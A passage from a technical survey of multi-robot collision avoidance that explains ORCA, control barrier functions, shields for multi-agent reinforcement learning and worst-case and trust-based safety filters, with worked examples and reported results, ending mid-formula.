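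Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha introduced reciprocal velocity obstacles in 2008 to deal with this. Each robot goes only halfway from its current velocity to one that would avoid the other. Robot A may choose a new velocity $v_A'$ if

$$2v_A' - v_A - v_B \notin VO^\tau.$$

In the example, A and B each change velocity by 0.3, which adds up to the required 0.6. They don't turn back because the formula depends on their current velocities only through the sum $v_A + v_B$, and equal and opposite changes leave that sum the same. When A tests its old velocity again, only the small change in position differs from before, so the old velocity still leads to a collision.

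However, the test allows A to pass B on either side. If A moves to its left to reach its goal while B moves to its own right, the robots move in the same direction and their corrections cancel.

### Half of the change for each robot

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg, Lin and Manocha developed with Stephen Guy, makes both robots use the same side. Each of them computes $u$, the smallest change that takes the relative velocity $v$ to the edge of the velocity obstacle, and $n$, the direction that points straight out of the obstacle there. The new velocities must then satisfy

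$$\big(v_A' - (v_A + \tfrac12 u)\big)\cdot n \ge 0, \qquad \big(v_B' - (v_B - \tfrac12 u)\big)\cdot n \le 0.$$

Each condition leaves the robot a half-plane of velocities to choose from. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\big((v_A' - v_B') - (v + u)\big)\cdot n \ge 0.$$

The velocity obstacle is convex, so it lies on the other side of the line through $v + u$. The new relative velocity is therefore outside it, and the robots will not collide for $\tau$ seconds if they keep their new velocities. A doesn't need to know which velocity B will pick from its half-plane, so either robot's task policy can learn freely as long as the filter enforces the rule.

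If the robots are not on a collision course, $u$ points towards the velocity obstacle, and its length is the smallest change in relative velocity that would put them on one. Each robot may use up to half of this margin.

With several neighbours, A has one half-plane for each. It looks for the velocity closest to the one its task policy proposed:

$$\min_{\|v'\| \le v_{\max}} \|v' - v^{\text{task}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(v' - (v_A + \tfrac12 u_j)\big)\cdot n_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every neighbour } j.$$

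The half-planes are linear constraints on just two unknowns, so linear programming methods can solve this quickly. In a dense crowd, though, there may be no velocity that satisfies all of them. A then falls back on a second program, which finds the velocity whose largest violation is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\|v'\| \le v_{\max},\, s} \ s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(v' - (v_A + \tfrac12 u_j)\big)\cdot n_j \ge -s \ \text{ for every } j.$$

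The fallback ignores the task, and it no longer guarantees that A avoids anyone.

The proof for A and B uses only their own two half-planes, so a third robot that ignores the rule doesn't directly invalidate the proof. But the third robot can leave A so little room that A has to use the fallback. A may then violate its half-plane for B, even though B has followed the rule.

Experiments with barrier functions suggest that always splitting responsibility for avoidance equally can work badly in a crowd. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. The robots could accelerate only along their headings. With equal shares, the filters had no solution at about half of the control steps, compared with about 6% when an optimiser chose the shares. In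 teams of unequal robots, the optimiser reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. However, it needs the state of the whole team. These robots are also much less agile than ORCA assumes, so ORCA itself could perform better than the equal-share filters did here.

Sah and Keshavan also tested a fallback that minimizes the worst constraint violation, as ORCA's does, but across all the robots together. In the 24 runs that needed it, robots lacked a solution at 10.7% of steps, compared with 17.3% when each robot relaxed its constraints separately. ORCA robots don't coordinate their fallbacks, so they would not get this benefit.

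### When B holds its course

Now suppose A follows ORCA and B drives straight on. A changes its velocity by 0.3 metres per second, and 0.3 is still missing. If the robots stayed where they were, A would halve the shortfall at each update, to 0.15, then 0.075, and so on. But they are approaching each other, and the same sideways distance needs a larger change of velocity when there is less time to cover it. This is what happens if A updates every half second:

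| Time | Change still needed | Change A makes | Distance at which the centres would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.60 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.50 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.43 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.75 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.38 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.88 m |

The robots' centres need to pass at least 1 metre apart. Each correction removes about half of the remaining shortfall, but the robots touch at about 1.5 seconds, just as the next update is due. By then A has changed its velocity by a total of 0.7 metres per second. A would have avoided B if it had changed its velocity by 0.6 metres per second at the start.

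With an update every tenth of a second, A makes ten corrections in the first second and falls short of the required distance by only about a millimetre. Adding a centimetre to the assumed radius would make up for this. So ORCA can cope with a neighbour that drives on without reacting, provided A updates often and can turn quickly. A real robot's limited acceleration may still prevent this. If A can accelerate at only 1 metre per second squared, its first correction takes 0.3 seconds, during which the robots come almost 0.9 metres closer.

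Frequent updates don't help against a neighbour that moves to the same side as A. If B answers A's first correction by changing its velocity by 0.3 in the same direction, the relative velocity is back to 3 metres per second, straight ahead. A again needs at least the full 0.6, with less time to achieve it. B can cancel each correction like this as long as it can match A's sideways speed. This can happen by accident, as when two people in a corridor step to the same side, but a robot that had learned A's rule could also do it deliberately.

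In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022) call an agent uncooperative if it moves without regard to the other robot, as B does when it holds its course, and adversarial if its moves never increase the safety margin. From a single update, A may be unable to tell an adversarial agent from one that chose the wrong side by accident.

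A could treat B as an ordinary moving obstacle and make the whole change itself. If the robots are on a collision course, this works when B drives straight on, and when B also makes its half of the change, they pass farther apart than necessary. If they are not yet on a collision course, taking full responsibility carries the same risk as with barrier functions, because both robots may use the same spare room. A would therefore need to make all of any correction but use no more than half of any spare room.

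### What the proof needs, and how barriers differ

The ORCA proof assumes that both robots follow the same rule and look equally far ahead. It also assumes that each robot knows the other's position, size and current velocity, and can change its own velocity instantly. Kim and colleagues point out that velocity-obstacle methods give guarantees only in velocity space and over a finite horizon. The robots can extend the guarantee by recomputing, but only if they find a solution each time.

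Enlarging the discs can cover errors in the measured positions and velocities. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019) write in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* that such conservative volumes often overestimate the probability of a collision, so robots give each other more room than they need.

An equally shared CBF turns out to be a special case of ORCA for robots that control their velocity directly. In the ORCA formulas, replace both current velocities with zero. As long as the discs don't overlap, the nearest point of the velocity obstacle is on its rounded front, and A's half-plane becomes

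$$v_A' \cdot \frac{p}{\|p\|} \le \frac{\|p\| - r}{2\tau}.$$

This constraint is the half-share of a barrier equal to the gap between the robots, with $\alpha = 1/\tau$. Standing still always satisfies it, however many neighbours there are, so A never needs the fallback program. A also doesn't need to measure velocities. *Distributed Motion Planning with Safety Guarantees for Self-Reconfiguring Robotic Boats* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar half-share barrier that needs only the neighbours' current positions, and tests it with up to 25 boats in simulation and four real ones.

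A loses the ability to react to what B is doing. If B keeps coming, A slows to a stop and gets hit, like the robot that kept to its half-share on a line. With ORCA and frequent updates, A would have gone round B. Even if both robots comply, the barrier alone can leave them stopped face to face, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pair their barrier with a planner that looks ahead.

Neither method can make a pedestrian do half of the collision avoidance. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the controllable robots compensate for the agents that can't be controlled.

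Barrier methods allow more variation in the settings of robots that follow the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that two robots stay safe when each uses its own value of $\gamma$, the constant that sets how quickly a robot may approach the limit. Adding their two constraints gives a valid barrier condition whose $\gamma$ is a weighted average of the two values. In their simulation, the robot with the larger value drove straight to its goal while the other robot drove around the first.

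ORCA has no such tolerance for different look-ahead times. In the example, the robots would first touch after 1.33 seconds, so if B looks only 1 second ahead, it finds no collision to avoid. ORCA even lets B speed up by 0.5 metres per second. A, looking 4 seconds ahead, has already begun to turn, but it makes only half of the needed correction because it assumes B will make the other half.

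## How do shields keep agents safe while all of them are learning?

Barrier functions and velocity obstacles turn collision avoidance into a geometric limit on each robot's motion. A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a written rule and a model of the environment. The rule can cover requirements other than distance, such as keeping a valve open for three seconds or having a warehouse robot make way for one carrying a shelf. However, the model must have a finite number of states, and the computation grows quickly with the number of agents.

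### From a written rule to a list of permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

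Engineers write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step"). Most of the tank's rule reads

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \wedge G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big).$$

The last part means that a valve that has just opened stays open for two more steps. A matching clause covers closing. The shield then takes four steps to build:

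1. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. This one keeps track of how long the valve has been in its current setting, and enters an error state if the agent breaks the rule.
2. Engineers write a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes everything the environment might do after each action. For the tank it contains the ranges of flow. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.
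3. The two automata together define a safety game. In each game state $g$, the environment picks an observation $l$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the game moves to $\delta(g,l,a)$. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule.
4. A solver starts with all the states in which the rule still holds. It removes any state where, for some observation, every action leads outside the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain form the winning region $W$.

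The shield permits exactly the actions that stay in this region:

$$\text{allowed}(g,l) = \{\,a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\,\}.$$

$W$ is the finite-state version of the largest safe set. The tank's game has 602 states. Its shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. The valve must also stay open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later.

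A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Koenighofer (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding. With post-shielding, engineers must also decide what the agent learns from a rejected action. If they assign it the reward that the replacement earned, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even if engineers penalise rejected actions. The shield therefore has to keep running after training ends.

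### Why learning cannot break the guarantee

As with other safety filters, the proof holds for every task policy, because learning can change how often an agent picks each action on its list but cannot add actions to the list.

The proof holds only if the environment fits the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count the agent as having won the game as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the solver ignores anything that could happen afterwards. Suppose a new pump delivers 3 litres per second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and up to 9 litres flow in over the next three seconds.

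Another agent can break the abstraction in the same way. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions cause a collision: orange moves left while blue stays, blue moves right while orange stays, or they try to swap places. If one shield controls both agents, it needs only one safe joint action in every state, and it is always safe for both agents to stay where they are.

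If orange runs without the shield, blue's shield still permits blue to stay in cell 3, because engineers computed it assuming that orange would be stopped from moving left. Engineers could instead treat orange's moves as part of the environment and solve the game again for blue alone. But then $W$ is empty, since orange can force blue back to cell 1 and run into it there. Blue can have a worst-case guarantee only if it has somewhere to escape to, or if the engineers don't count being hit while standing still as a failure.

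### One shield for the team, or one for each region

A central shield collects every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield described by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. It permits every joint action that the rule and the abstraction allow. However, it needs the whole team's state and instant communication at every step. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four agents have 625, and the number of states grows similarly. The researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

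Factored shields divide the map into regions, each with its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Each shield needs only the states and proposed actions of the agents in its region, plus the information exchanged for border crossings, but waiting at borders can make routes longer.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents learned with CQ-learning, a method that takes the other agent into account only where the two get in each other's way. These are averages over ten training runs:

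| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Neither design had any collisions. Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for a shield. With a simpler learning method, larger penalties still left some collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. In two further tasks with four agents, learners without a shield collided about 207 times in the first and 14,419 times in the second over 20,000 training episodes, while learners with factored shields never collided. The unshielded agents did earn more reward in the second task.

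Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that factored shields save computation only if few agents ever interact. When many agents gather in one region, the computation for its shield explodes as it does for a central one. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge when agents meet and split when they part. Brorholt and colleagues note that dynamic shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety for all time.

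### Two agents and one forbidden pair

Without communication, each agent needs its own list. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how this can reduce the team's reward, using an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same moment. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that the team earns 10 points for (1,0), 4 for (0,1) and 1 for (0,0).

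The simplest way to write separate lists is to permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Neither agent may then play 1, because the other might also play 1. That leaves only (0,0), which earns the team 1 point.

If agent 2 must always play 0, its own shield enforces this by taking 1 off its list. Agent 1 can then safely have both actions on its list, and the team can earn 10 points with (1,0).

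| Arrangement | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | 0 or 1, unless agent 2 plays 1 | 0 or 1, unless agent 1 plays 1 | 10 |
| Independent lists | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 must play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 must play 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 4 |

No pair of separate lists can allow all three safe joint actions, because putting 1 on both lists also allows (1,1), which is unsafe. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance which agent's list leaves out 1.

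Learning can't lead agent 2 to break the obligation, because its shield never lets its policy play 1. The obligation fails if someone switches off agent 2's shield or replaces agent 2 with an unshielded agent. Agent 1 still has 1 on its list, and its policy has learned to play it. The first time agent 2 plays 1, the result is (1,1), even though agent 1 has kept to its list. Agent 1 gets no warning because both agents choose at once. If agent 2 breaks the obligation in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

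With independent lists, agent 1 would have played 0, and (0,1) is safe. Those lists give each agent a worst-case guarantee against the other, but in this example the team loses 9 out of 10 points. The obligation recovers those points, but the guarantee then depends on the agents cooperating.

### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), compute a central shield and then split it into local ones. For every state, their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries adding actions one at a time to each agent's list of allowed actions. It accepts an action only if every joint action this makes possible is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

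In the two-agent example, if the algorithm starts from (0,0) and considers agent 1 first, it can add 1 to agent 1's list because the new possibility, (1,0), is safe. It then rejects adding 1 to agent 2's list because that would make (1,1) possible, which is unsafe. Agent 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call right of way. If the algorithm had considered agent 2 first, agent 2 would have had right of way and the team could have earned at most 4 points. The order is arbitrary and does not depend on reward.

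On the grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used, splitting the shield reduced the agents' freedom surprisingly little. The central shield permitted 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the local shields permitted 22.07. The lists of permitted actions shrink mainly when agents are close together.

With either kind of shield, the agents had no collisions in testing, while unshielded agents had up to 12.3 per 100 episodes. Unshielded agents also collided thousands of times during training (Melcer, 2024). Returns were slightly lower with local shields than with the central one in most of the eight test conditions. The largest gap was 80.3 against 88.4, but many differences were within the margin of error.

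A second task gave the agents momentum but let them observe only their relative positions. From random starting points, unshielded agents committed 115.7 violations per 100 episodes and earned an average return of 33.2. With local shields, they committed none and earned 80.5. The shields inferred momentum from how the relative positions changed from step to step. The agents' own policies could not do this because they had no memory.

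The local shields need no communication while they run, but all agents must be able to compute the same observation independently. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses the case where agents observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) measures how much is lost when agents have a limited view. Its local shields track every situation consistent with what an agent has observed so far, and permit only actions that are safe in all of them.

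In their test, agents picked at random from their permitted actions on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, two agents collided in 73% of runs and both reached their targets in 27%. None of the shielded agents collided. With the more permissive of two shields, the results depended on how far the agents could see:

| Agents | Distance each agent sees | Shield found no safe action | All reached their targets |
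|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | own cell only | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A more conservative shield always found a safe action, usually by keeping agents where they were. Two agents using this shield reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

All these designs depend on a correct hand-written abstraction. Melcer and colleagues report that several early versions of theirs contained "subtle but serious bugs", even though their worlds were small grids. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers instead train a shield for cooperative agents without a predefined model or safety rule. This removes the hand-written abstraction, but the usual proof is based on that abstraction and so no longer applies.

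### Obligations in a fixed order

Computing a central shield before splitting it still takes too long for large teams. Brorholt and colleagues skip that step and compute each agent's shield separately. They test this on a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and nine learning agents control the others. Each agent observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

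A first attempt requires each car to keep a safe gap to the car in front. No shield can enforce this for most of the cars. A car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, and a collision leaves both cars at a standstill, so the car that was hit can no longer control the gap in front of it.

Each car's shield can rely on the car behind not to hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so engineers compute its shield first, without relying on any other car's obligation. They then compute the next car's shield in a model where the rearmost car never hits it, and continue up the line. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each component's guarantee assumes that others keep theirs. The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, in which two cars are each shown to be safe only by assuming that the other is.

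Computing separate shields takes far less computation than computing a central one. With three cars, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it in all nine cars. Separate shields can be more restrictive than a central one because the agents cannot coordinate their actions from moment to moment.

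If one car runs without its shield and hits a second car ahead of it, the safety proof can also fail for a third car. The second car stops and can no longer keep its own obligation, which the third car's shield relies on.

The shields also made learning easier. No car has to expect a hit from behind, so its observations depend only on the cars ahead. The agents can therefore train one at a time, starting from the front, each behind cars whose policies have stopped changing. This removes the non-stationarity that learners normally cause for each other.

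Brorholt and colleagues scored the cars on the sum of their gaps over 100 seconds, where lower is better. Shielded agents choosing at random scored 71,871, and shielded agents trained in sequence scored as low as 26,435, with no violations in testing. They were compared with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents together, which ran without a shield but with a penalty for unsafe gaps. Its best policy scored 16,854 by keeping very small gaps and risking a crash. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded agents trained in sequence reached a cost of 172, against 291 for MAPPO.

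### Obligations certified together

A fixed order isn't always available. If the ten cars drove around a ring road, every car would have another one behind it, and no shield could come first. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the agents' obligations at once. They call the set of obligations a contract, and certify it if it passes two tests. First, the obligations together must imply the safety rule for the whole team. Second, the starting state must lie in a region $W$ where every state $x$ has a non-empty list $R^i$ for each agent such that

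$$\text{Post}(x, a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R^1 \times \cdots \times R^n.$$

Here $\text{Post}(x,a)$ is the set of states that could follow joint action $a$. In words, the agents can combine their permitted actions in any way and still end up in $W$.

The obligations can depend on each other in a circle because the proof proceeds one time step at a time. If every agent has met its obligations so far, the lists ensure that every agent also meets them at the next step. The theorem requires every agent to choose its action from its list at every step. The agents don't need to communicate while the system runs, but each must be able to work out its own list from what it has observed.

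In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. With independent lists, the runner can never enter a doorway, because an agent might step off its plate. The contract obliges the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may go through.

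If one of them left anyway, the door would shut behind the runner. Giving the runner a more cautious list then wouldn't help, because it would already have no way back.

Adalat and colleagues ran 15 algorithmic variants in six cooperative environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. Eight variants learned without shields, including some that penalised violations or tried to limit them during training. Five used ordinary shields, and two used contracts. Before training, a search checked many candidate contracts and kept those it could certify:

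| Environment | Safety rule for the team | Do ordinary local shields exist? | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep every gap within its limits | Yes | 22 of 12,001 |
| Flatland | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | Yes | 337 of 4,097 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | Yes | 390 of 4,097 |
| Connector | Keep reserved routes clear | No | 81 of 4,097 |
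| RWARE | Make way for robots with requested shelves | No | 16 of 1,369 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | No | 1 of 2 |

Where ordinary local shields existed, contracts earned more reward, and their learning curves approached those of a shielded learner that chose all the agents' actions centrally. Adalat and colleagues compared the methods on reward, since the theorems already cover safety for agents that use certified lists. Three runs per setting are too few to measure the size of the gain precisely. The stronger result is that contracts produced working local shields in three environments where the ordinary method had none. (For Pressure Plate, the ordinary shields in the comparison used a stricter rule that kept the runner away from the doors.)

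During training, a selection algorithm tries out the certified contracts and increasingly favours those with the highest recent team return. In the two-agent example, it could learn that agent 2 should hold back, whereas Melcer and colleagues' algorithm leaves the choice of agent to chance. The contract with the longest lists of allowed actions isn't necessarily the best, because a stricter one can make it easier for the agents to learn to coordinate. Searching for contracts before training can take a long time, but training itself took about as long as with ordinary shields.

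Switching between contracts is safe only if all the agents switch together, and the theorem covers only switches made between episodes. Suppose one safe contract requires agent 2 to play 0 and another requires agent 1 to play 0. If agent 2 switches to the second contract while agent 1 is still using the first, both are allowed to play 1, so they can play the unsafe joint action (1,1) without either breaking its contract.

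## Can a filter hold against any behaviour, or learn whom to trust?

Shields based on contracts keep a team safe only while every agent keeps to its list of permitted actions. A worst-case filter relies only on the other agents' physical limits. It usually requires extra distance or time, so some researchers have built filters that monitor each neighbour and leave less room around the ones that behave well.

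### A safe set that no opponent can break

When other agents are around, the controls that keep a system inside a control-invariant set have to work whatever those agents do. A set $\Omega$ that contains no failures is robustly controlled-invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,d) \in \Omega \text{ for all } d \in \mathcal{D}.$$

As before, $u$ is the robot's action, $f$ gives the next state, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all actions $d$ the other agents could take. The robot picks $u$ without knowing $d$, so the same $u$ has to work for every $d$ in $\mathcal{D}$.

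A robot is in a corridor with a chaser in front of it and a doorway behind it. The chaser can drive at up to 2 metres per second, the robot can back away at up to 1, and the robot is safe once it reaches the doorway. The robot can lose a distance $m$ before the chaser is too close, and it is a distance $L$ from the doorway. If the robot backs up at full speed, $L$ falls by 1 metre each second, and $m$ falls by at most 1 metre each second whatever the chaser does. So $m - L$ never falls, and the states with $m \ge L$ form a robustly controlled-invariant set. From any other state, a chaser at full speed gets too close before the robot reaches the doorway, so no larger set would work.

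The game between the robot and its most harmful opponent gives the same set, because the game's value $V$, the closest the system comes to failure, is $m - L$ here. If the robot has 4 metres of margin and 3 metres to go, it arrives with 1 metre to spare against the best possible chase and at least that much against any other.

The calculation of $V$ already assumes the chaser's most harmful action, so a chaser gains nothing by practising for a year or studying the filter's code. Several chasers who learn to work together gain nothing either, as long as $\mathcal{D}$ includes every combination of their actions.

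The filter can fail if the chaser is faster than modelled. If a new motor lets the chaser reach 3 metres per second, a robot that starts with $m = L = 3$ loses its margin after 1.5 seconds, halfway to the doorway. A second chaser missing from the model could also defeat the filter. So could a chaser that learned to approach from a blind spot, because the robot would no longer know $m$.

Because engineers can solve the full game only for systems with a few state variables, practical filters often check less. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, give a worst-case constraint for another team of robots with bounded speed:

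$$\min_{\|v\| \le v_{\max}} h(p',\, q + v\,\Delta t) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(p, q).$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the robot's current and next positions, $q$ is the other team's current position, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the barrier's value that the robot may use up in one step. The worst velocity points straight at the robot, so engineers can use an ordinary barrier with a safety radius enlarged by $v_{\max}\Delta t$. In a simulation, two teams of two robots crossed diagonally, and one team waited for the other. Each robot's filter also limited that robot's speed, so no robot could exceed the assumed maximum.

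Such a check covers only one step. In the corridor, suppose both machines choose a new velocity every tenth of a second and $m$ is 0.1 metres. The robot can back up 0.1 metres while the chaser advances 0.2 metres, which leaves $m = 0$. Backing up therefore passes the check, but at the next step no action does. The enlarged radius gives a lasting guarantee only if the robot can keep finding acceptable actions, which a robustly controlled-invariant set ensures.

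### When one robot can answer for the whole team

Lederer and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to teams with noisy motion and partly unknown dynamics. They first use reinforcement learning to train a policy purely for safety. Let $J(x)$ be the expected total penalty for unsafe states when following this policy from state $x$, with later penalties counting for less. The barrier is $h(x) = \xi - J(x)$, where the threshold $\xi$ is low enough that $h$ is negative in every unsafe state.

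Noise makes the next state $x^+$ uncertain, so the filter needs a single number to summarise the possible values of $h(x^+)$. Lederer and colleagues use

$$H_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta h(x^+)}\big],$$

which gives more weight to bad outcomes as $\beta$ grows. Suppose an action leads to $h = 2$ with a probability of 90% and to $h = -1$ with a probability of 10%. The ordinary average is 1.7, but $H_\beta$ is 0.93 for $\beta = 1$ and $-0.54$ for $\beta = 5$.

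Each robot $i$ then looks for an action $u_i$ that satisfies

$$\min_{u_{-i}} H_\beta(x, u_i, u_{-i}) \ \ge\ \alpha h(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $u_{-i}$ stands for the other robots' actions. (In this formula a larger $\alpha$ is stricter, because it is the fraction of $h$ that must remain.) Because the barrier describes the whole team, one robot that passes this test is enough, but the test is hard to pass. If two other robots are close enough to hit each other, a third robot on the far side of the room may have no action that rules it out.

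A central filter can have a solution when none of the local ones does, because it needs only one safe combination of actions, while a local filter needs an action that is safe whatever the other agents do. For example, suppose the two robots on a line that must keep $v_A + v_B \le 2$ can each drive forward at up to 3 metres per second but cannot reverse. A central filter can choose 1 metre per second for both. Robot A's local filter must allow for $v_B = 3$, which would require $v_A \le -1$, so it has no solution, and neither does B's.

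The fallback for such cases uses the safe policy, which satisfies the condition with stricter constants $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\varepsilon$. The difference is a safety margin that the $M$ robots can divide:

$$\Delta(x) = (\bar\alpha - \alpha)h(x) + \bar\varepsilon - \varepsilon, \qquad \|u_i - \pi^{\text{safe}}_i(x)\| \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{M L_h L_i}.$$

The constants $L_h$ and $L_i$ limit how much a change in robot $i$'s action can change $h$. If every robot stays within its radius, the team uses no more than $\Delta(x)$ in total. A robot can always satisfy this constraint by following the safe policy exactly.

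The robots can switch between the two rules without communicating. If at least one robot has a worst-case action, the others' fallback actions can do no harm. If none does, they all use the fallback.

If one robot stops running the filter, the team loses its guarantee in any state where it depends on the fallback, and keeps it only where another robot finds a worst-case action, meaning one that is safe whatever the others do. In a simulation with two agents pulling a shared mass on springs, the worst-case test failed mainly when an agent came close to the safety limit. The guarantee therefore tends to depend on cooperation in the states where a defector would be most dangerous.

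For a run of $K$ steps, the theorem bounds the probability of a violation by

$$\delta = 1 - \big(1 - e^{-\beta(\alpha h(x_0) + \varepsilon)}\big)\big(1 - e^{-\beta\varepsilon}\big)^{K-1}.$$

With $\beta\varepsilon = 7$, the risk over 100 steps is at most about 9%. But Lederer and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0$ in their experiments, which makes the bound 100% for any run longer than one step. The good results there come from simulation and don't follow from the theorem. The distributed filter performed almost as well as a central one on the spring task. In a collision-avoidance task with two to four agents, violations fell as $\beta$ rose. The filter suits only small teams, since every robot needs the state of the whole system and the search for the others' worst actions grows quickly with team size.

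### Teams among agents that nobody controls

Pedestrians and human drivers will not run a fallback policy, so the controllable robots have to make up for them. In the filter that Peng and colleagues design for this, at least one robot must be able to observe each uncontrollable agent, and the robots exchange estimates over a connected network. Robot $i$ then computes its own cautious version of the shared barrier:

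$$\hat h_i = h(\hat x_i) - \vartheta_i.$$

Here $\hat x_i$ contains the robot's own state and its estimates of everybody else's, and $\vartheta_i$ is a correction that changes over time. The robot also knows the true current value of $h$, for example from a distance sensor, so it can compute the error $e_i = h - \hat h_i$. If a pedestrian's sudden move makes $h$ drop, $e_i$ shrinks towards zero. The update rule then raises $\vartheta_i$ steeply, which lowers $\hat h_i$ and makes the filter react. Peng and colleagues prove that $e_i$ stays positive. The true barrier $h$ is therefore always above $\hat h_i$, so keeping $\hat h_i \ge 0$ also keeps $h$ positive.

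The uncontrollable agents' speed must have some limit, but engineers don't need to know what it is. However, the proof assumes that each robot's program has a solution. In the simulation, three controlled robots shared a space with an uncontrolled one, and one of the three had to stay within 1.25 units of it. All the constraints held, but the uncontrolled robot was only driving to its own destination, with the same top speed as the others. If it had driven away at twice that speed, the robot following it could not have kept up, whatever its filter computed.

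### Trust that changes the rate of approach

Because worst-case filters can leave most of a team stuck, Parwana and colleagues try to recover some of the lost freedom by giving each neighbour a trust score. Robot $i$ applies the constraint

$$\frac{\partial h_{ij}}{\partial x_i}\dot x_i + \min_{\dot x_j \in \hat F_j}\frac{\partial h_{ij}}{\partial x_j}\dot x_j \ \ge\ -\alpha_{ij}h_{ij},$$

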